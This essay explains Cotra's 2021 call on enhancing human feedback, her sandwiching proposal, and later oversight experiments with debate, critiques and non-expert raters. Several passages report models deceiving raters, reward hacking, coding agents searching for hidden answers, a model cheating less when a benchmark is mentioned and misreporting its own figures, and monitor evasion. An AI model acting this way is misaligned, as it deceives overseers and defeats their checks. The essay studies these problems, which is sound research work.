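# Ajeya Cotra's 2021 Call for Research on Enhancing Human Feedback

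## What the 2021 call asked for and why

In October 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked researchers to propose projects in four areas of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that are more capable than their designers and still reliably try to do what the designers intended. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on its staff, wrote the description of one area, *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*. Her text, a page or two long, addresses a practical problem with training models partly on people's ratings, which become unreliable once a model does things that the raters cannot follow.

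Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, worked closely with the foundation Good Ventures and counted extreme risks from AI among its causes. Cotra later led its technical AI safety programme and has since moved to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, according to the interview *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026).

To train a model on human feedback, developers usually have it produce several answers to a prompt, and people score the answers or say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those judgments. The developers then adjust the first model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) so that its answers get high predicted scores. OpenAI used this method in 2020 to improve text summaries, and Cotra linked to that work. The main alternative is to base the reward on an outcome metric, a simple measured result such as profit, with no human judgment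 of how the model achieved it.

### The terms of the call

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the call's account of the risks from AI, released an incomplete draft in August 2021 and asked for comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. According to a reply under Bergal and Beckstead (2021), *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP*, the request was "an experiment for us" and they did not yet know whether there would be more.

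In the draft, Open Philanthropy offered up to $750,000 per project and set a deadline of 1 December. abergal (2021) posted the final version on 28 October as a series of forum posts, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. By then, Open Philanthropy had raised the maximum to $1 million over at most two years and moved the deadline to 10 January 2022, which it later extended by a week. Anyone could apply, from academia, industry or neither, with a project description of two to five pages. In its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for fine-tuning access to OpenAI's larger language models. That mattered for Cotra's area, since the models it listed as publicly available were the much smaller GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B.

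Besides human feedback, the areas were measuring and forecasting risks, interpretability (working out what a neural network computes internally), and truthful and honest AI. Beckstead and Bergal tied them to four ways in which training on human-made rewards could fail:

- *Inadequate human feedback*: the model's behaviour has consequences that are too difficult or too slow for people to evaluate.
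- *Deceiving human evaluators*: a model with bad objectives and a good understanding of its raters behaves in ways that only look good.
- *Competent misgeneralization*: a model behaves well in training, then competently pursues the wrong objective in new circumstances.
- *Deceptive misgeneralization*: a model behaves well in training in order to get deployed, and pursues its real objective afterwards.

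Cotra's area addressed inadequate feedback. The August draft treated deception of the raters as a special case of this, but the final version made it a separate failure. That left her area with what looks like the easier problem, raters who cannot tell good from bad, rather than models that learn about their raters and tailor their behavior to them. In practice, the two problems are hard to separate. If raters make predictable mistakes, training on their ratings rewards whatever exploits those mistakes, whether or not the model has any representation of the people it is misleading.

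### Cotra's argument

Suppose a developer trains a very capable model to maximise a company's quarterly profits. The easiest way to do this may be to steal, manipulate whoever keeps the records, or capture regulators so that the company can sell shoddy products. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Cotra argues more generally that the best way to maximise a simple metric may be to gain enough power to tamper with the instruments that measure it, deceiving and disempowering people along the way.

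Human ratings look safer because the rater inspects the action itself and scores how good it is likely to be overall. A rater who sees a proposal to steal will mark it down. Raters can also encourage habits that help people stay in control, such as explaining beforehand why an action will be beneficial.

This holds only for actions that the rater can understand. Cotra's example is a model that avoids blatant theft but enters complicated financial contracts that amount to theft. Raters could penalise everything they do not understand, which would close the loophole but also rule out every good action too complicated for them. The resulting model would be less valuable, and models trained on profit might outcompete it. Cotra therefore asked for ways to give adequate feedback on models that outperform their raters, without relying on outcome metrics.

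One half of this dilemma is stronger than the other. If a share *p* of the proposals that a rater cannot follow are good and worth *g* each, and the rest do harm *h* each, then approving all of them is better than rejecting all of them when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*. With *p* = 0.9, *g* = 1 and *h* = 5, approval is better, because the average benefit per proposal is 0.9 and the average harm is 0.5. But training lowers *p*, because it pushes the model towards whatever scores well, and a proposal that only has to look good is easier to find than one that also has to be good. Once *p* has fallen to 0.8, the average harm is 1.0 and the average benefit is only 0.8, so rejection is better.

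There is now some evidence of this drift, though from AI graders rather than people. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on models trained to answer medical and science questions under graders of different quality. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the grades rose sharply during training, while scores from a stronger reference panel improved much less and then levelled off. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. It agreed with the panel 92% of the time, compared with 76–82% for the weaker grader. So Cotra seems right that trusting a fallible rater gets riskier as training goes on, and the experiment gives some reason to think better raters are worth using.

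The case against penalising actions that raters can't understand is weaker. Such a penalty also rewards the model for making its actions comprehensible, for example by writing a plainer contract or adding a note on what each clause does, as Cotra's remark about rewarding explanations suggests. The developer loses only the value of actions that nobody can explain to a rater with reasonable effort, plus the effort spent explaining the others. That loss might be small in bookkeeping and large in chip design. Explanations also help only if raters can tell true ones from merely plausible ones, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

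The competition step in Cotra's argument also depends on facts outside machine learning. A company whose model steals through contracts can be sued and lose customers, so the profit-trained model wins only where the harm stays hidden or falls on someone else. Cotra is right to say only that cautious models "may" lose out. Some outcome metrics are safer to train on than quarterly profit. A program that checks a mathematical proof line by line is very hard to fool, so a developer who trains on its results runs little of the risk she describes. Beckstead and Bergal acknowledged in a footnote that there may be workable approaches that use no human feedback.

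The remaining trade-off varies by task and is severe for work that is hard to explain and can't be reliably checked, which includes most professional advice and most of running a business. For that kind of work, Cotra's request makes sense even if she overstates the dilemma, because any method that lets raters follow more of what a model does reduces the downsides of both options.

### Four problems to work on

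Cotra offered four questions as starting points. The simplest is how raters unfamiliar with computer science or economics can give feedback that leads a model to explain the subject accurately. These raters can tell whether an explanation is clear, but they will score a clear but wrong explanation the same as a clear and correct one unless the procedure distinguishes between them.

She also asked about an agent in a virtual environment that raters can only partly see, or whose rules they do not understand. For example, a simulated warehouse robot might report that it shelved a box in an aisle with no camera. This setup appeals to experimenters because they can see the whole simulation and count exactly how often a false report got a good rating.

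Translation into or out of a language the raters do not know creates a similar gap with ordinary text. The raters can judge whether the English reads well, but not whether the translation is faithful. They could have the model translate its output back and compare the result with the original, but a model that consistently mistranslates a word in both directions would pass this check.

The remaining question is how a model would behave if the outcome metric were added back to its reward alongside human feedback, and the metric favoured something that raters cannot consistently detect. Cotra's example is a negotiation game in which lying earns more money. If a lie adds Δ to the model's reward, raters catch it with probability *q*, and each catch subtracts a penalty *P*, then lying raises the expected reward whenever Δ > *qP*. For example, if a lie gains 20 and the penalty is 50, lying raises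 the expected reward at a detection rate of 30%, where the expected penalty is 15, but lowers it at 50%, where the expected penalty is 25.

Raising the penalty without improving detection would teach the model to say as little as possible, because raters will flag some honest statements by mistake and the model would be penalised heavily for them. Over-cautious rating causes the same problem. Also, *q* is an average over many kinds of lie, and training favours the kinds that raters miss.

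### Four ways to help a rater

Cotra then suggested strategies for improving on naive human feedback in settings like these. An invented example can illustrate them all. A patient who takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, asks a model whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The model fluently replies that it is, because the two drugs act on different systems. The reply is wrong, because ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and, in some patients, the combination can harm the kidneys. A rater with no medical training gives the reply 8 out of 10.

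A second model, the **helper model**, reads the reply and gives the rater a note on its flaws or contradictions, or relevant information from the internet. Here it might quote the lisinopril leaflet, which warns about ibuprofen's class of painkillers. The rater still gives a single score, but now it is a 3. This should help if people find it easier to check a flaw than to spot one. But if the helper is rewarded when raters feel helped, it will learn to raise persuasive objections, some of them false. A helper built from the same base model may also share the mistake about the drugs and raise no objection.

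One response is to make the helpers compete. Cotra linked to *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Each earns its reward partly by exposing the other's falsehoods. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth.

With **decomposition**, the rater answers smaller questions instead of judging whether the reply is good advice. These might be what class of drug ibuprofen is, whether the leaflet warns about that class, and whether the reply passes the warning on. Each takes a minute to answer using the leaflet, and together the answers determine the score. But somebody has to choose the questions, and if they leave out drug interactions, the rater will confidently give the reply an 8. Errors also accumulate. If a verdict needs ten correct answers, and each has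 an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

The other alignment paper Cotra linked to, also from 2018, is *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei. It turns this idea into a training method. A person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the model answer the parts, and the model learns to produce the combined answer directly. The process then repeats with the improved model.

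**Longer and longer reflection.** The rater judges the same reply without assistance but with more time. The rater gives it 8 after one minute, 5 after ten minutes and reading a web page about lisinopril, and 3 after an hour of reading. The developer trains the model on judgments of all these lengths, then tests whether its behaviour holds up against judgments that took longer than any in training, say five hours. Success would save a lot of money, since one five-hour judgment takes as much labour as 300 one-minute ones.

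The extrapolation may be wrong. A rater's opinion can move steadily in one direction for an hour, then reverse in the third hour when the rater discovers that the warning applies mainly to long courses of treatment. Some gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing Finnish, also can't be closed by five hours of thought.

**Automatic quality control.** Software checks the ratings afterwards, without giving raters anything new. It discards ratings that are more likely to be wrong and gives extra weight to those that are probably right. Cotra did not specify how to identify them, but natural candidates are agreement among raters and performance on questions with known answers. Agreement works well against carelessness. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. But the ibuprofen reply is misleading, so raters can agree on the wrong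 answer. If each rater has only a 30% chance of seeing through it, the majority is right 16% of the time, and a filter that discards dissenting ratings will usually remove correct ones, such as that of a rater who read the leaflet.

Quality control looks like the weakest of the four when used alone, because it removes noise, while inadequate feedback mostly involves errors that all the raters share. It might do more when combined with the others, for instance by giving extra weight to raters whose quick scores tend to match their considered ones.

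### What Cotra most wanted to fund

Cotra was especially interested in projects that fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known large language model, or a similar model. She also favoured projects in which non-experts rate work that calls for expertise, such as legal or medical advice, programming or physics questions. She had proposed a similar approach in a March 2021 post, with experts checking how well the non-experts had done.

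Cotra also preferred research that systematically studied how each technique changes the way performance grows with the amount of human labour. Comparing techniques at a single amount of labour can mislead. Two methods may give equally good models after 100 hours of rating, even though one has already reached its limit because further hours only add ratings with the same blind spot. If the other keeps improving up to 10,000 hours, it is the better method, but a comparison at 100 hours would not show this. This was probably the most expensive of the three requests to meet, since it means repeating an experiment at several sizes.

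Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, covered the call in his *Alignment Newsletter* when it came out. He read Cotra's section as a request to test existing proposals on existing systems, and his list of proposals was longer than hers. Alongside debate and amplification, it included recursive reward modeling, in which people use models they have already trained to help evaluate the next one. He did not mention quality control or the question about mixing feedback with a metric. Shah liked all four areas and was "excited to see what comes out of them". He gave a separate opinion on each of the other three but not on Cotra's, so we can't tell from his review which of her strategies he thought would work.

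Training on outcomes has since become common for leading models, mostly through automatic checks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) describes how developers train coding agents on tasks from real software repositories and reward them when the test suite passes. Gui gave such models hard, unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them searched for it anyway, some in the project's history and some across the whole filesystem. The newest models cheat less often. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in environments that invite cheating and found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and its Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But in one environment Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, and in some runs the model misreported the numbers in its own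 code. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, the software equivalent of Cotra's story of theft and contracts. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called that method a stopgap because it rewards a high score and not real help (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

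## Sandwiching as a test of oversight

Cotra's preference for non-experts rating expert work came from her longer March 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She argued there that researchers should practise alignment on existing models, and she proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which non-experts train a model that knows more than they do and experts who took no part in the training check the result.

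Cotra wrote the post in a personal capacity. Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to prioritise such work, and she told readers it was not seeking applications. She credited people at OpenAI and DeepMind with similar ideas, and said that conversations with Christiano and with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had shaped her thinking.

### GPT-3 and health advice

Cotra's main example was getting health advice from GPT-3. The model had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text plausibly, so it might answer a question about a rash the way a random internet user would, mistakes included. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had.

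Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it could potentially outdo some reference group at a task. The group could be a modest one, such as workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The researcher Abram Demski objected in the comments that GPT-3 would then be superhuman at almost any subject people write about. Cotra accepted that the label was awkward and said she was looking for tasks where a model does badly mainly because of misalignment, not because it lacks the ability. This criterion is clearer but harder to apply, since bad health advice looks the same whichever the cause. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher has to show that the same model gives better answers after better training.

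She also limited the proposal to fuzzy tasks, such as giving health advice or writing summaries and stories, which have no exact training signal and which people have to judge. Go is not a fuzzy task, because its rules determine who won. This gave DeepMind an exact signal for training AlphaGo Zero, which plays better than any person and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Cotra thought most work on self-driving cars fell outside her proposal, because simple measures such as distance from other cars were probably adequate. She also excluded projects that only made models bigger.

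The closest existing work was OpenAI's 2020 research on summaries. A model wrote better summaries of Reddit posts than the people who had written the posts, but OpenAI's raters could still judge its work. Cotra wanted to move on to models that also have better judgment than their raters.

Cotra saw sandwiching as practice for the long-run problem of supervising models that are more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything. Engineers usually learn by building prototypes, and early practice might expose serious failures while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. It would also build practical knowledge, such as how to choose and train raters, and provide more helpful AI assistants before the most dangerous systems arrive. Finally, it might uncover or confirm a lasting solution to alignment, and she attributed between a third and three quarters of the work's total value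 to this possibility.

### How the experiment works

In a sandwiching experiment, the model sits between people who are less capable than it is at a task and people who are more capable. Cotra's coding example has three steps:

1. Software engineers write solutions to simple programming puzzles and rate a model's attempts. Developers fine-tune the model on this data, which gives them a reference for what it can do under good supervision.
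2. Developers fine-tune another copy of the original model using only people who cannot code. These people may use helper models, smaller sub-questions or other assistance.
3. Developers compare the two models. The method succeeds if the one trained by non-coders does as well as the one trained by engineers.

Suppose the engineers' model solves 80 of 100 new puzzles, a model trained on the unaided ratings of non-coders solves 50, and one trained by non-coders with assistance solves 71. The assistance has then closed (71 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 70% of the gap. Researchers need the unaided score to measure how much the assistance contributed, and the engineers' score to judge whether 71 is close to the limit of the model's ability.

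John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, stressed in the comments that the experts and their data must be completely absent from the training being tested. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more. Developers could easily break this rule by accident, for example by training the helper model on engineers' code reviews. The engineers' judgment would then reach the non-coders through the helper, and the method might fail on tasks that have no experts.

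Cotra gave two other examples. In one, people who know very little about economics or physics train a model to answer long questions on the subject. In the other, people fluent in only English or only French train a translation model, perhaps with just a dictionary for the other language. These tasks are fuzzier than the coding puzzles, where even a non-coder can run a program and see whether the output looks right.

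In August 2021, another researcher posted a list on the Alignment Forum of what a sandwiching project needs:

- **A trustworthy measure of success**, based on experts or some other source of truth.
- **A capable enough model**, which can do better at the task than the people training it.
- **Room for improvement.** Ordinary training on the non-experts' ratings must fall short, mainly because it rewards the wrong thing.
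- **A plausible plan** for doing better, as simple as possible.

The researcher then scored a possible project against this list. In the project, people who each see only about 200 tokens of a document, or roughly 150 words, would train a model to answer questions about the whole text. The project got 5 out of 5 for its measure of success, because other people could read the full document and check the answers. It got 3 for the model, because the model's advantage came from an artificial restriction on the raters, and 4 for the plan, in which one model finds a supporting quotation and another judges it. It got only 2 for room for improvement, because existing models might already do nearly as well without the new method. The earlier example would have the same problem if unaided non-coders could already train a model to solve 78 puzzles, since even a perfect method would add only two more.

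### From the post to the call

Seven months after Cotra told readers not to apply, Open Philanthropy invited applications for very similar work. Cotra did not use the terms "sandwiching" or "narrowly superhuman" in the call, but non-experts rating legal advice or programming correspond to the less capable group in a sandwiching experiment.

Most of the suggested methods also came from the post, where Cotra had proposed dividing a problem among many people and using helper models to explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers. She had also proposed having models explain their actions in simpler terms, and finding ways to train raters and separate their good judgments from their mistakes. The call repeated the ideas of using helper models and splitting problems into smaller questions. It also suggested automatic quality control, a version of her earlier idea of separating good judgments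 from mistakes. Training on longer and longer reflection was a new idea.

However, Cotra did not ask applicants to include the upper layer, in which experts help train a reference model or check the results. This allowed other designs, such as the partly hidden virtual environment, which needs no experts, but applicants had to work out how to show that feedback that looked better was actually more accurate. The post is the better guide to designing an experiment, though the call covers more kinds of project.

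### Deception, commerce and speed

One objection was that a model might behave well during training only because it expected to gain more freedom later. Cotra admitted that her projects were not designed for this problem, often called the treacherous turn. She replied that no equally practical line of research tackled it directly, and that much of the risk from AI came from more ordinary failures. She also expected milder forms of treachery to appear first, which would give researchers a chance to study them.

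That last prediction looks reasonable. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when a prompt mentioned a benchmark, which may be a mild case. But sandwiching would not catch a model that consistently behaves better when it seems to be being tested, because the model would behave well for the experts too.

Another objection was that companies already want useful models, so charitable funding would add little. Cotra answered that a company would hire the engineers rather than struggle with non-coders. It would also choose easier tasks and rely on shortcuts that work for only one product. She guessed that spending on human feedback was at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research.

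Later events support her distinction, because commercial demand spread the basic method of fine-tuning on human feedback without producing much of the research she wanted. In a review posted under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* about 20 months later, a reader noted that many people were now fine-tuning language models this way but that there had been little work on sandwiching.

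Impressive demonstrations might also attract more money to AI in general and bring dangerous systems sooner. Cotra estimated that total spending on AI was about 100 times the spending on the work she proposed. An extra dollar for that work would therefore have to attract about $100 in other investment to speed up both by the same proportion. Ben Pace, who selected the post as a featured article on the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded, because he thought people concerned about AI risk had sometimes had that much leverage. The ratio is a reason to doubt that a typical project would do much harm, but a single demonstration could still do so by changing what investors believe.

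### Looking inside the model instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of the post. Yudkowsky liked the health example because he thought it exposed a deeper problem, which was that GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. He had more hope for research that finds and applies such knowledge inside the model than for adding training signals from outside. Cotra made her wording less focused on human feedback and added a footnote about understanding models' internal reasoning, though she said she had no good project ideas for it.

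Hubinger suggested asking researchers to make language models answer honestly. He feared that a project on medical advice would spend most of its effort on engineering specific to medicine. Cotra replied that a focus on honesty might lead people to fix errors that are already easy to notice. Hubinger found this fairly convincing but still worried about wasted engineering.

Tools for looking inside a model might reveal that it has the information to give a better answer than it does. Developers can use sandwiching to test whether these tools are useful, by giving them to the non-coders and seeing whether more of the gap closes.

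Yudkowsky saw another use for sandwiching, in which people who are easy to fool supervise a system and people who are harder to fool check whether it misled them. This works only while the system is too weak to fool the checkers as well. He also warned against trying too many times. If developers test 20 useless methods, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Retesting the winner with new experts and new tasks would catch most such flukes.

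### Can non-experts ever close the gap?

Wentworth's comment, posted on 6 March 2021, was more critical of human feedback in general. He expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to be "completely and totally doomed", because training would favour outputs that look good to people whether or not they are good. Such projects might still produce the most impressive demonstrations, because outputs that look good to people also look good to investors and engineers. He pointed to *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, in which a person asks for a fusion generator design but doesn't think to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb.

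Wentworth made an exception for sandwiching, which he thought was the most promising part of the proposal. But he thought there was an 80% chance that nobody could solve it in a way that worked across subjects without a major conceptual advance. Cotra agreed that outputs which only look good were a major problem, but she thought that researchers had put little effort into sandwiching and that its difficulty was still unknown.

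Wentworth replied that people had faced similar problems for centuries. He gave the example of a business owner who knows no law and hires a lawyer, and said he expected an owner with legal expertise to usually end up with a better contract. Shah suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well. That would be impractical, but many copies of an AI system, each handling a small part of the problem, might achieve something similar. Wentworth saw no reason to expect many short bursts of thought to match one long one. Shah conceded that the comparison was loose, and Christiano, whose amplification method depends on this working, said nobody yet knew whether it would.

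The contract example gives good reason to doubt that assistance will close the whole gap, but less reason to doubt that it helps, since most owners get a better contract with a lawyer than without one. A partial gain would fail Cotra's strict test but could still make a model more useful. It would be less reassuring for safety, because further training would lead the model to exploit the remaining errors.

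Sandwiching also needs experts whose judgment people accept. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that people can disagree about moral questions without anyone having made a mistake. Wentworth replied that most human values are too obvious for people to think of as moral questions, such as not wanting an AI to flood a room to fill a cauldron. Sandwiching can test for failures like that, but it can't settle who should count as the expert on a disputed moral question such as abortion.

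### When no expert knows better

Sandwiching stops working once a model outperforms every available expert. In an appendix, Cotra argued that if a method had worked across several subjects and for people of different abilities, without ever relying on the experts' knowledge, it would probably keep working a little beyond that point. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to state the conditions that any such claim depends on. For example, a method that works on a model with a poor understanding of human psychology might fail on one with enough understanding to manipulate people.

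Cotra offered three ways to keep checking, mostly using the example of a model that picks stocks better than any hedge fund analyst:

- **Assist people at both levels.** Analysts and ordinary people each train a model with the best assistance available. If the assistance makes up for the lack of expertise, the two models should behave similarly. They might also agree because both groups trusted the same faulty helper.
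- **Use hindsight.** Researchers compare a model trained on the assisted analysts' judgments with one trained on what prices actually did over a year. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is slow to collect and luck affects it heavily.
- **Look inside the model.** Researchers could first develop tools that let professional Go players learn new ideas from AlphaGo Zero. Analysts might later use similar tools to examine how a model chooses stocks.

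Cotra wanted to use hindsight in research but was wary of relying on it to train very capable systems, which might eventually tamper with the records of outcomes.

In July 2022, Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that training a powerful model on human feedback across many tasks would probably lead to an AI takeover if developers made only naive efforts at safety. Raters' mistakes would reward the model for deceiving them. A reader asked whether she had turned against her 2021 proposal, which seemed to involve similar training. She replied that she was "still fairly optimistic about sandwiching" and had considered naive strategies to contrast them with better ones. She thought careful versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling could make a significant difference, and that researchers could use sandwiching to test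 them.

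## What happened when non-experts oversaw stronger models

Anthropic published the first sandwiching experiment in November 2022, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022). The paper called Cotra's proposal "as-yet-untested", cited her March 2021 post and thanked her for feedback, but did not cite the October call. With help from an unreliable model, participants answered hard questions better than they or the model did alone. In later trials, people's advantage over the model has mostly been smaller, and in one it disappeared.

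### The first test

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned on human feedback. Bowman and colleagues tried it on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is mostly practice exam questions, from high school to professional level, in subjects such as law and sociology. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers gave participants only five minutes, so they had to rely on the assistant, which had the whole story.

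Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without any help. They could question the assistant however they liked, and reset the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again. Their average accuracy was:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
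| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90% | 94% |

Bowman and colleagues' unrounded figures imply that assisted people closed about 40% of the gap between the best model result and the experts on MMLU, or (75.4 − 65.6) / (90.0 − 65.6), and about 37% on QuALITY, or (76.8 − 66.9) / (93.5 − 66.9). They did not calculate these percentages themselves. The expert figures are rough. The MMLU figure is another team's guess at what a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from groups of people with no time limit. Since both describe groups, the participants' confidence-weighted vote may be the fairer comparison. It closed 51% of the gap on MMLU and 72% on QuALITY.

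The researchers left out two parts of Cotra's design. First, they didn't train the model. Participants could only talk to it, so the scores measure how well a person and a model answer together, not how the model behaves after training. Bowman and colleagues thought this mattered little because developers could probably train a model on the answers that such teams produce. Second, they used the tests' answer keys instead of experts, which works for exam questions but not for fuzzy tasks.

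The experiment was also easier than the real problem because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn how to question the assistant effectively. Nobody supervising a model that outperforms every expert would have those answers. Seeing them probably helped only a little, since accuracy rose by an average of just 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

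The results exclude the best unaided performer on each task. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, both well above the model. Excluding them fits Cotra's design, but it also removed the people with the least to gain from a fallible assistant.

On MMLU, participants' confidence rose from 54% to 80%, faster than their accuracy. When the combined vote on a question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Someone who trusted only those answers on MMLU would still have accepted about 16 wrong ones out of 84.

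### Judging the model or deferring to it

A person can outscore a model without ever spotting a mistake in its answers. Suppose someone knows a share *k* of the answers, recognises which ones they know, and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model is right on the same share *m* of the questions they know and the questions they don't, the person scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*, which is *k*(1 − *m*) higher than the model's score.

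MMLU questions have four options, so a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%, as the unaided participants did. The assistant also scored 57% when asked directly. If that person accepted the assistant's answer to every question they didn't know, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what the assisted participants scored. On QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, but assisted participants scored 77%, so they may have done more to check the assistant's answers. Some asked the assistant for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

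*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found signs of deference in Anthropic's data. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and the gap was wider in a second set of conversations. If cross-examination were exposing the assistant's errors, longer conversations might have led to correct answers more often. However, people also ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference.

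Recchia and colleagues, whom Open Philanthropy funded, then ran two studies using questions that non-experts would know very little about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the model's answer was right 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They estimated how likely each option was to be correct, talked to an OpenAI model, then estimated again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. They corrected the model on 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong. Since they scored 71% overall, they must also have rejected its correct answer on roughly 100 of the other 576.

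Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. They scored 73% overall and the others 69%, and the gain from talking to the model did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who had read the arguments were less easily swayed. On average, they roughly tripled the odds they gave the model's answer, while the others multiplied them by about five. They also did better than the others where the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

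The second study gave people far more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, a freelancer read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half also received a list of questions to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as those who had it scored 73% and the others scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert to useful information. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, so combining the model's answer with web research was no better than using either alone.

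Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they earned $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true claims, and people may become more confident each time they confirm one. For example, someone checking the earlier reply about ibuprofen and lisinopril would soon confirm its claim that the two drugs work in different ways.

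The researchers acknowledge that they tested only simple forms of help on two-option questions, and that some participants may not have tried very hard. People in the first study had no outside sources, and the model sometimes argued for the right option in conversation after choosing the wrong one when asked directly. Many of the successful corrections in that study came from noticing that the model had contradicted itself, which would not work on a model that is consistently wrong.

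### Debate and critiques

Debate relies on showing people both sides, and two trials have tested it on people with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Participants questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy arguing for a side chosen at random. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with the single copy.

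*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people across five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser again made no significant difference. The starting score was low because about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic, and 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts verify them, so the trial lacked the expert check that a sandwiching experiment requires.

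Both trials compared debate with an adviser who was right only half the time. A real model usually argues for the answer it prefers and is right more often. Researchers call this baseline open consultancy. Carro and colleagues also put their questions to models they considered weaker than the debaters. Without seeing a debate, GPT-5.2 got 85% right and Gemini 3 Flash got 93%. A participant who accepted either model's answers would have done much better than one who judged a debate. Debate could still be worth using on a model that might be trying to mislead people, since accepting its answers would be dangerous. But neither trial shows that debate lets people make full use of an honest model. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern leading model.

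Written critiques have helped people slightly outperform a stronger model. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 annotators school mathematics and English exam questions that were too hard for most of them. On the mathematics questions, the annotators scored 44% alone and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. Annotators who read two of the model's solutions scored 69%, and those who also read its critiques of them scored 70%, so most of the improvement came from the solutions. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered the score to 66%. Critiques helped more on the English questions, which used a smaller model, raising accuracy from 59% to 67%.

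### Giving people the cases they judge better

Researchers at Google DeepMind had more success by having people judge only the cases where the AI was unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence by how much its verdicts agreed. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, while individual people averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%.

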